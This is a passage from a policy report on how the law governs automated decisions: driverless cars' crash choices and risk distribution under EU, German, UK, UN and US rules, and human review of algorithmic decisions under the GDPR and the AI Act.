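The EU system must also "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users, which could support swerving towards the one pedestrian. The Court of Justice would decide what the EU regulation means, under the EU's own guarantee of dignity rather than the German constitution, and lawyers outside Germany do not all share the German view of counting lives. An expert panel that advised the European Commission in 2020 declined to prescribe answers to every dilemma and wanted the public to help find them.

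Under the regulation, the system "should" also take the vulnerability of road users into account. The regulation uses "vulnerable road users" for groups such as pedestrians and cyclists, so this clause most likely means that the car should be more careful with someone on a bicycle than with someone inside a lorry. It probably does not allow the car to rank two pedestrians by age, even if one of them is a frail man of 80.

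Under the ban, a car may still take into account that someone is a child. For automated parking, the regulation specifically calls for attention to children and prams. A car may slow down near a child because children move unpredictably, but once it can no longer avoid endangering someone, it may not use the same information to decide whom to hit. The distinction makes sense in theory, but the two uses may be hard to separate within a single piece of software.

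The EU has amended the regulation since 2022 without changing these clauses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect in March, mainly added rules for cars that park themselves. The EU's special scheme still allows only 1,500 registrations per type a year for other driverless vehicles, but the amendment prepares for unlimited numbers of self-parking cars. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their direction of travel. A car that slow can nearly always stop, so it should hardly ever face a dilemma.

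### What an approval authority checks

In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the operating permit. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that puts the act into practice, requires the manufacturer to declare that the vehicle meets the requirements and to submit a safety concept, a description of its functions and a catalogue of test scenarios. The car must recognise people, animals and objects, predict their movements, weigh the risks to all affected interests and choose a manoeuvre consistent with section 1e. The authority can later demand access to the software and algorithms, so it can find out whether a car treats older people differently. It must revoke the permit if the vehicles no longer comply with section 1e(2).

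EU type-approval also starts with documents. The manufacturer must list every input the system uses, explain how each affects the car's behaviour and analyse how the car decides on emergency manoeuvres. An input labelled "estimated age" should lead the authority to ask questions. The authority also makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has implemented it.

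The car is then tested on a track and on the road. The European Commission's list includes tests in which the car has to avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing in front of it at 5 km/h or a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. None of the listed tests makes the car choose between two people. The authority may add scenarios, but official guidance gives it little help in designing one. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), written for the Commission's research centre, explains many of the requirements but gives no guidance on the part of Annex II that contains the clause. An addendum on testing with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) also leaves that part out.

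The authority could test whether the software treats children and adults differently by placing a child-sized dummy on the left and an adult-sized one on the right, running the scenario many times in simulation, then swapping the dummies and running it again. The car would pass if, for example, it always steered left, whichever dummy it hit. If its path changed when the dummies were swapped, the software would be treating them differently, and the manufacturer would have to explain why.

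A review of documents alone could miss such a difference. If a manufacturer trains its software on recordings of human drivers, the software may learn to favour children because the drivers did, even without an input called "age". It is also unclear whether a system "provides for" a weighting that nobody intended. The clause is worded as if an engineer would write the preference down, and it works best against a manufacturer whose engineers have done so.

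The regulation is more definite about the total number of deaths. It gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative standard for an acceptable system, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 taxis each driving ten hours a day would cause roughly one death every two years. The manufacturer has to show that its cars are no more dangerous overall than comparable vehicles with human drivers, but it does not have to show how they distribute the remaining risk between a group of five and a person on their own.

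## Safety standards without a moral rule: the UK, UN and US approach to driverless cars

EU type-approval limits how a driverless car may choose between people and also requires the car to be safe overall. The UK, the United States and the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations rely almost entirely on overall safety. They assume that making cars crash far less often than human drivers do will spare many more people than any rule about whom a car should hit.

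### The case for regulating crashes

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the longest driverless record. By March 2026 its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. The trade publication EVwire reports that, over those miles, Waymo counts 45 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 48 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. Even if all three were dilemmas, the best possible moral rule could have changed only who was hurt in them, whereas better driving prevented 45 crashes by Waymo's count.

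Delaying driverless cars while legislators debate moral dilemmas would also hurt people. Waymo's cars now drive more than four million miles a week, and the company estimates that this prevents one serious crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping a fleet of this size off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more serious crashes.

Regulators can also check a car's crash record, because collisions produce police reports and insurance claims. People who disagree about whether a car should save the greater number of people can still agree on how many pedestrians it has hit. Whether a car would favour one pedestrian over another is much harder to observe, because the situation may never occur. Supporters of this approach can accept that dilemmas matter morally and still think a statute is a poor way to settle them.

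### The UK's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will allow the transport secretary to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally" with nobody monitoring the road. Under the Act, a car drives safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The assessment depends on the place and circumstances, so a car might pass for city streets but not for mountain roads in winter.

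The transport secretary must use a statement of safety principles to explain what is acceptable. The statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The second aim concerns overall safety, so on its own it would allow a fleet that made the roads more dangerous for cyclists, as long as other people gained more.

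In June 2026 the British government published a draft statement of ten principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Most cover what a driving examiner would check, such as following the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large driverless fleet, so companies could not collect enough data to show that they had met the target, and crash statistics would arrive only after authorisation. This weakens the argument that regulators can simply measure crashes, because ministers will have to decide whether to authorise a car based on simulations, track tests and limited trials.

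Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for machines that don't get tired. The department answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the emerging international rules would delay the safety benefits.

Principle 6 comes closest to a rule about who bears the risk. Under it, a driverless car should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 calls for particular consideration for people more at risk, such as cyclists, children and disabled people. The draft does not mention dilemma situations. If a risk arises, the car should try to minimise the potential for harm.

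The road safety body PACTS (2024) noted that the government had promised a fairness principle while the bill was before Parliament. Of the 59 people and organisations that answered the question about the principle, 85% supported it, according to the Department for Transport's summary of responses. A few opponents said fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that the emerging UN regulation already covered it. Several respondents worried that sensors might not recognise wheelchair users or small children, but the department recorded no disability group among the 80 responses it received.

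The draft does not define "disproportionate". It could mean any increase in one group's risk that other groups do not share, or only an increase that is large compared with what everyone else gains.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement, and until it takes effect ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act. The consultation ran until September. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the statement as a draft after MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). Separate rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, and an expert at the University of Warwick welcomed the power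 to suspend or withdraw a permit on safety grounds.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations of their kind. Regulation No. 185 was still a draft on 30 July, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notification. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

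Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. It must also have a system for managing safety throughout the company. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) calls these two requirements the basis of the regulation. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring its cars after they go on sale. The regulation refers to a "competent and careful human driver" as a general standard, much as the British Act does.

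Calling a risk "unreasonable" is a value judgement, since somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable and for whom. The manufacturer makes the first proposal in its safety case, and the approval authority accepts or rejects it. An authority that checks only whether the total risk is acceptable has little reason to ask how the manufacturer distributed that risk. This division of work may still be sensible for a new technology, and the motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

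The forum adopted a second text for countries that do not use type-approval, such as the United States. It has no force there until the federal government turns it into a domestic rule.

### Federal and Californian rules

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect. The standards mostly concern equipment, such as brakes and lights, and do not specify how driving software should share risk among road users.

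NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, they must report serious crashes within five days, including any in which the car strikes a pedestrian or cyclist. But the crash reports alone do not give a crash rate, which also requires the distance driven. IIHS, the American car insurers' research institute, ran into this problem in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It examined 736 crashes on public roads and judged that about 22% were serious enough to report to the police. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles and 50 involved Cruise, a former competitor. Only Waymo's mileage was available, so the institute could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

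Federal reform plans have mostly aimed to make driverless cars easier to sell. In 2025, the Transportation Department set out to revise standards written for human drivers, such as those on windscreen wipers. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill drafted in the House of Representatives in early 2026, proposed a safety case for driverless systems. It also proposed raising each manufacturer's annual limit on vehicles exempt from ordinary standards from 2,500 to 90,000.

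States regulate how vehicles are driven. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the cars to the public. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Before public use, the manufacturer must certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to fine.

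One of those traffic laws requires drivers to leave at least three feet (about 0.9 metres) when overtaking a cyclist. The software largely determines how much more space the car leaves.

### Who bears the risk in ordinary driving

Choosing the gap is a moral choice even if nobody crashes. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the ethics of driverless cars is largely about mundane situations like this, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. The engineer Noah Goodall made a similar argument in 2016 in terms of risk management. A car that moves away from a lorry in the next lane gets closer to whatever is on its other side, so its position on the road exposes some people to more risk and others to less.

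When an empty robotaxi overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, the more room it gives the cyclist, the less it leaves for the oncoming cars. The table gives invented figures for serious injuries per 100 million such manoeuvres. A fleet of 50,000 cars would perform that many manoeuvres in a year if each car overtook five or six cyclists a day.

| Who drives, and how close to the cyclist | Cyclists injured | People in oncoming cars injured | Total |
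|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, various distances | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Robotaxi, 1.0 m | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Robotaxi, 1.5 m | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Robotaxi, 2.0 m | 2 | 8 | 10 |

All three settings halve the total number of injuries, so a regulator that looked only at the total would approve them all. But at one metre, the robotaxis injure a third more cyclists than human drivers do, and only people in cars benefit. An engineer sets the distance months in advance, much as the lender sets its cut-off, and no car ever has to choose whom to hit.

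Existing rules settle part of the question. California's three-foot law permits the one-metre gap. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, and Principle 6 would probably exclude the one-metre setting anyway because that setting increases the risk to cyclists. But the two remaining settings each make both groups safer than human drivers do, and neither the Code nor the principle determines which is better. The German ban on using personal characteristics doesn't settle the choice either, because it applies only when an accident is unavoidable.

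Either distance can be justified. At 1.5 metres, the two groups share the risk equally. At two metres, the cyclist, who poses very little danger to others, bears less of the risk than people who chose to travel in heavy, fast vehicles.

Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have built considerations like these into software. Their algorithm, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, estimates how likely each possible path is to injure each person nearby and how badly. It then weighs the total risk, how unequally the path distributes it and how much falls on the worst-off person, and can also account for who created the danger. The team tested it in about 2,000 simulated traffic situations. In the robotaxi example, total risk gives no reason to prefer any of the three settings, while equality and concern for the worst-off both favour 1.5 metres.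 Giving enough weight to who created the danger could change the answer to two metres. The algorithm still depends on a value judgement, expressed as weights that a regulator could read and question.

A careful driver would wait behind the cyclist until the road was clear, which would reduce both risks and is often the right answer. But if each robotaxi waited ten seconds, the fleet would lose about 278,000 hours a year to prevent at most ten serious injuries, and would delay waiting customers and the traffic behind. Deciding how much delay is acceptable to prevent a serious injury is another value judgement. Human drivers make it too, though each makes it separately and most do so without thinking.

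Engineers might also object, probably correctly at present, that nobody knows such risks precisely enough to distinguish five injuries from eight. That is a good reason to distrust the table's exact numbers, but the company still has to program some distance, and uncertainty about the effects does not make the choice neutral.

### What crash rates show about different road users

The best available data so far suggest that driverless cars are not reducing the total by endangering cyclists or pedestrians. Waymo reports that, over 220 million miles, its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the cities where it operates (Quartz, 2026).

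*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. It found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no statistically significant increase in any of the 11 types. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an earlier study in the series corrected the human crash rates for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes. Insurance data support the overall result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of new cars with modern safety technology.

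Waymo supplied the data for much of this research, and its cars drive only on city roads it has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply to other companies or to country lanes. Even so, reductions this large are hard to explain by the choice of benchmark alone.

The figures still do not show whether the cars distribute the remaining risk fairly. An earlier update on Waymo's website gives the percentage reduction in injury crashes for three groups and the number of crashes avoided. Readers can use these to calculate the approximate number of crashes in each column.

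| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 67 | 5 | 92% |
| Cyclists | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| Motorcyclists | 31 | 6 | 81% |

All three groups are much safer with Waymo, but pedestrians gained the most. They would have been involved in nearly half of these crashes with human drivers, but were involved in only about 5 of 18 with Waymo. The motorcyclists' share rose from about a fifth to a third. With so few crashes, chance could explain the shift. It might also reflect how the cars drive, or that software can avoid a pedestrian more easily than a motorcycle approaching at speed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares across all the companies that report to NHTSA, which can be done without the missing mileage. But shares alone cannot show whether anyone is safer. In the Waymo comparison, the motorcyclists'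 share grew even though their injury crashes fell from 31 to 6.

Totals for large groups can also hide differences within them. A count of pedestrians does not show whether a car recognises wheelchair users less reliably than people on foot, and the figures may omit a cyclist who swerves into a ditch to avoid a robotaxi.

Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence. Americans died on the roads at a rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, according to figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), or roughly three deaths per 220 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without a single death. (The national rate includes motorways and rural roads, so this is only a rough guide to city driving.)

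The same problem would make it hard to detect the one-metre setting from injuries. Cars using it would injure eight cyclists a year instead of six, but a fleet no worse than human drivers would injure eight or more by chance in about one year out of four. The distance is much easier to measure, because the cars can record how much room they give every cyclist, which would provide 100 million observations in the same year. The UK Act lets ministers require companies to collect and share information, so ministers could ask for those records and would know within days which setting a company had chosen.

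## Does a human reviewer change who decides?

A lender, an employer or a job centre can have an employee review the software's output before making a decision, whereas nobody can review a driverless car's swerve before it happens. If the employee's involvement is meaningful, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system's classification under the AI Act stays the same.

The GDPR's approach makes sense only if a competent reviewer adds enough to replace the protection of Article 22, and if courts can tell such a reviewer from someone who just clicks "approve". Supporters of the AI Act's approach don't need to assume as much. They may think highly of reviewers and still doubt that a provider selling the same product to 500 employers can count on them. But the Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it relies on reviewers too, though at a later stage.

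Evidence cannot settle whether applicants are owed a hearing as a matter of respect. If they are, they should get one even when it doesn't change the decision. But most people defend human review on the practical ground that reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. The EDPS (2025), the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, says human involvement is increasingly seen as necessary to guard against risks such as algorithmic bias. Court cases and experiments can test whether reviewers do catch those mistakes.

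### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Much of the dispute was about the drivers' demand to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

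One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Three of them had received messages with no details of the alleged fraud. The four argued that software alone had made the decisions, that they had lost a vital source of income, and that they had had no chance to respond. Uber answered that its software only made the first check, using dozens of rules, and that two employees then made the final decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that Uber's internal protocols required those employees to analyse other facts as well.

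The judges examined what the employees had actually done under this review procedure, which was respectable on paper. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them. The risk team worked in Kraków, and Uber failed to show that its checks were much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. The court therefore treated the three decisions as solely automated and in breach of Article 22. The other driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human intervention plausible.

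An interview is good evidence of review because it can bring out facts that the software lacks, such as a passenger's request for a detour. It does not prove that the interviewer had an open mind. It was still sensible to expect Uber to provide the evidence, since a company can record what its reviewers read and how often they clear a driver, while the driver sees only that the account is closed.

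The court also ordered the companies to disclose information, including Ola's earnings profiles and fraud probability scores (Lomas, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, 2023). Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply fully (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

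The judges limited the right to an explanation of the algorithm to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. For example, because a human was involved, the driver who got an interview lost both the protection of Article 22 and the explanation that the other three could demand, even though the same software had raised the suspicion.

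In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for a simpler version of the same practice. Uber had deactivated drivers with no human intervention, either temporarily on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and has stopped (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber is appealing and says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

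### What a reviewer must know and be able to do

Other authorities have had to make the same distinction. The table is based on the Uber ruling and on cases in Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*.

| Case | What people did | Solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, three drivers | Staff supposedly checked the fraud warnings | Yes |
| Uber, one driver | Staff interviewed the driver first | No |
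| Foodinho, food delivery, Italy | Employees set the system's parameters in advance | Yes |
| Exam software, Portugal | Professors were to act on fraud scores without guidance on how to read them | Yes |
| CaixaBank, Spain | Employees used customer profiles but judged each case themselves | No |

In the Portuguese case, a university wanted software to monitor students through their webcams and score how likely they were to be cheating. Professors had full authority to decide whether to investigate, but nobody had told them what a score of, say, 70 meant or when to disregard it. The regulator expected that they would usually confirm the software's results.

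Mike concludes that reviewers must be able to understand the output, hear the person concerned and reach a different result. The Dutch authority took a similar position in a 2025 draft and added that reviewers must actually use their power to overrule the algorithm when a case calls for it. The legal scholar Claudio Sarra goes further and would count only a specific intervention that would have altered the outcome. Read literally, that test is too strict, because a loan officer who spends an hour on a file and rightly confirms the refusal has still reviewed it.

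A company that avoids Article 22 by showing that people make its decisions still has to obey the rest of the GDPR. The Spanish authority accepted that CaixaBank's employees used independent judgement, but still fined the bank €6 million for failing to inform customers properly about their profiles and for relying on invalid consent.

### Two algorithms for the unemployed

Austria's public employment service developed a program called AMAS to estimate jobseekers' prospects from characteristics such as age, sex, education, health and caring duties. The program sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The medium group would get the most intensive support. The low group could use 90–95% of the available measures but not expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

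In August 2020, the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but the guidelines did not legally bind the service. The authority also thought that advisers with shortened appointments might routinely adopt the computed value. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that the lawfulness of the processing was a separate question from whether the service prevented such misuse. The higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment two weeks after SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice had looked at how heavily a decision relied on a score.

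On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the employment service. It found that advisers always interviewed jobseekers first, had training in factors the program ignored, such as debt and housing, and had to depart from the computed value when their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and managers could see if an adviser accepted every result. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). By the time of the ruling, the service had already deleted the data and abandoned the project (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*).

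These safeguards are much better than Uber's, but the court was judging a system that had run only as a voluntary pilot. The service had planned to make it compulsory in January 2021 but never did. The court saw no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions, but that was a prediction about how busy people would behave.

Poland had tried a similar arrangement at full scale. From 2014, its job centres used a computer interview and other data to assign each unemployed person to one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. About 2% of people ended up in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III (HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*). Those in profile III had the least chance of support.

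Staff at Polish job centres could change the software's profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to ministry figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, published in 2015. Yet staff did not think the software was nearly always right. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Panoptykon said clerks rarely changed profiles because they lacked time, feared having to justify a change to their superiors, and saw the computer's result as objective. The government decided to end the scheme after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data in a statute.

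Even an excellent adviser in the Austrian system could have corrected only which group a person was placed in. Doris Allhutter and colleagues reported in 2020 that the low group consisted of people with less than a 25% chance of working for six months in the next two years. An adviser who learned that a mother had found childcare could move her up a group. But the adviser could not change the value judgement the employment service had made when it set the 25% threshold and chose to deny expensive courses to the people with the worst prospects.

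### Experiments with biased advice

The most relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw the sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score of 12 pairs of applicants, and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

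The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first, of 460 people, had no AI. The second, of 474, received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality. The third, of 477, received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

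The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not for Germans. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following its advice. So a group of reviewers can disagree with a system very often and still pass on its bias. This complicates a scope test based on meaningful involvement, because a court examining these professionals' work would see plenty of independent judgement.

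The experiment has limits. Participants earned about five euros and saw a few facts in a table, whereas a recruiter can call an applicant's former employer. Their pay rewarded them for choosing the better performer, not for being fair. That incentive may be realistic, because participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the system and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

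Other experiments have found much greater reliance on AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were equally qualified, so a recommendation could easily decide the choice, which may partly explain why reliance was greater than in the European study.

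Training does not reliably solve the problem. In a small 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's suggestions. Doctors who received correct suggestions scored about 85% on average. Those who received suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases averaged about 73%.

### When review does help

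The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), and found that staff had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

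The staff could notice when a score looked odd because they had independent information, including the family's records and what the caller had told them. A later study of the same county by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Reviewers can therefore reduce a disparity as well as pass one on, although a smaller gap does not prove that they chose the right children.

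In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she has knowledge that the system lacks, and least useful when she reviews the same data in less time.

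A lender could test this on its own staff. The invented lender refuses 300 applicants at a cut-off of 600, and 225 of them would have repaid. A reviewer who reversed 40 of these refusals at random would, on average, approve 30 good payers and ten who default. The lender earns €500 per repaid loan and loses €4,000 per default, so it would lose €25,000 overall. If a better reviewer found 36 good payers among her 40, the lender would gain €2,000. Both reviewers overrule the machine equally often, so a regulator that looked only at the override rate could not tell them apart.

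### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies cause harm as a result. An agency can introduce a flawed or controversial tool by promising that a human will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result, even if that employee had little power over it.

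Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. Green would then give the public a say in whether to approve the tool. In Austria, this would have meant testing whether advisers corrected bad scores before the service relied on them to do so, and debating openly who should lose access to expensive training.

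He objects to treating a reviewer as a reason to ask fewer questions about the tool. This does not show that agencies should remove their reviewers. The hotline staff in Allegheny County improved on a faulty score, and an institution can treat its own assessment as a formality just as easily as an employee can. His objection is a problem for Article 22, because adding a competent human there relieves the company of duties. It is less of a problem for the AI Act, where oversight is one duty among several and does not excuse a provider from testing its system for bias.

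### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy.

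The people overseeing a system must, as far as is appropriate, be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, or stop the system. They must remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

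The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that awareness alone will achieve little. The rule about disregarding the output is more useful, but only if the overseer has time to apply it and some basis for disagreeing. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both laws for neglecting the quality of oversight.

Fairness makes the overseer's job even harder. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can identify a biased decision without knowing what the unbiased one would have been. Suppose a provider designs a hiring tool to shortlist equal shares of male and female applicants, while the employer's overseer thinks fairness means shortlisting whoever has the most experience. When she changes the list, she may be correcting the tool or introducing a bias of her own. The Act does not specify whether the provider's idea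 of fairness binds her.

Good oversight could also reduce an applicant's rights. Sarra has pointed out that an employer that follows the AI Act closely may introduce enough human involvement to take its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The applicant would then lose her right under the GDPR to contest the decision and keep only the AI Act's narrower right to an explanation. This need not happen, because a supervisor can oversee a system without reviewing individual decisions. A supervisor who watches error rates on a dashboard and can switch the tool off may satisfy much of the AI Act's Article 14 without reading any applications, and the decisions would still be solely automated.

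### Four cases under the proposed GDPR

In November 2026 the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre for Europe's trade unions, published Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec's study of how the Digital Omnibus would affect workers. They applied the proposed GDPR changes to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, including cases against Uber and Ola. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the results.

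The authors conclude that Uber would have had a stronger case over the closed accounts, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if employees could have made the same decisions. In the cases about access to information, the companies would have had broader grounds for refusing. An employer could object, for instance, that a worker wanted the data as evidence for an employment dispute rather than to exercise data protection rights. Workers might then need legal help to get records that their employer holds.

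This kind of analysis can show which steps in a successful claim depend on wording that the proposal would change, but not how a court would have ruled, since Uber's lawyers would have argued a different case and the judges would have had new wording to interpret. Four cases also cannot show how many workers would be affected. The analysis covered only claims that had succeeded under the present law, so it was much more likely to find lost protection than any benefit.

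It also holds everyone's behaviour constant. Under the present rule, a company has a reason to add a token reviewer and deny that its decisions are automated. If the law allowed it to automate openly, it might drop the reviewer and either keep the savings or spend them on proper hearings for people who complain.

Uber could also have lost the case even if it had won the argument about necessity. The governments' draft of May 2026 keeps the present safeguards, including the chance to contest a decision. Uber had told the drivers that its decision was final, and there was no evidence that it had given three of them a chance to explain their side.

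## Who judges whether a system is covered?

Under most scope tests, the company that uses or sells a system is the first to judge whether the law covers it. Before drivers took Uber to court, only Uber had judged whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to its account closures. Similarly, a lender decides whether its loan officers' involvement is meaningful, a New York employer decides whether a ranking outweighs its other criteria, and a software company decides whether its product only prepares a decision. Each of them has more duties if the law covers its system. Cars are the main exception in Europe, because an authority must approve a design before the manufacturer may sell it.

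### Why companies judge themselves

The company usually knows best whether its system is covered. It can look up what the software predicts and ask its recruiters how they use the ranking, whereas an official would have to start from a sales brochure.

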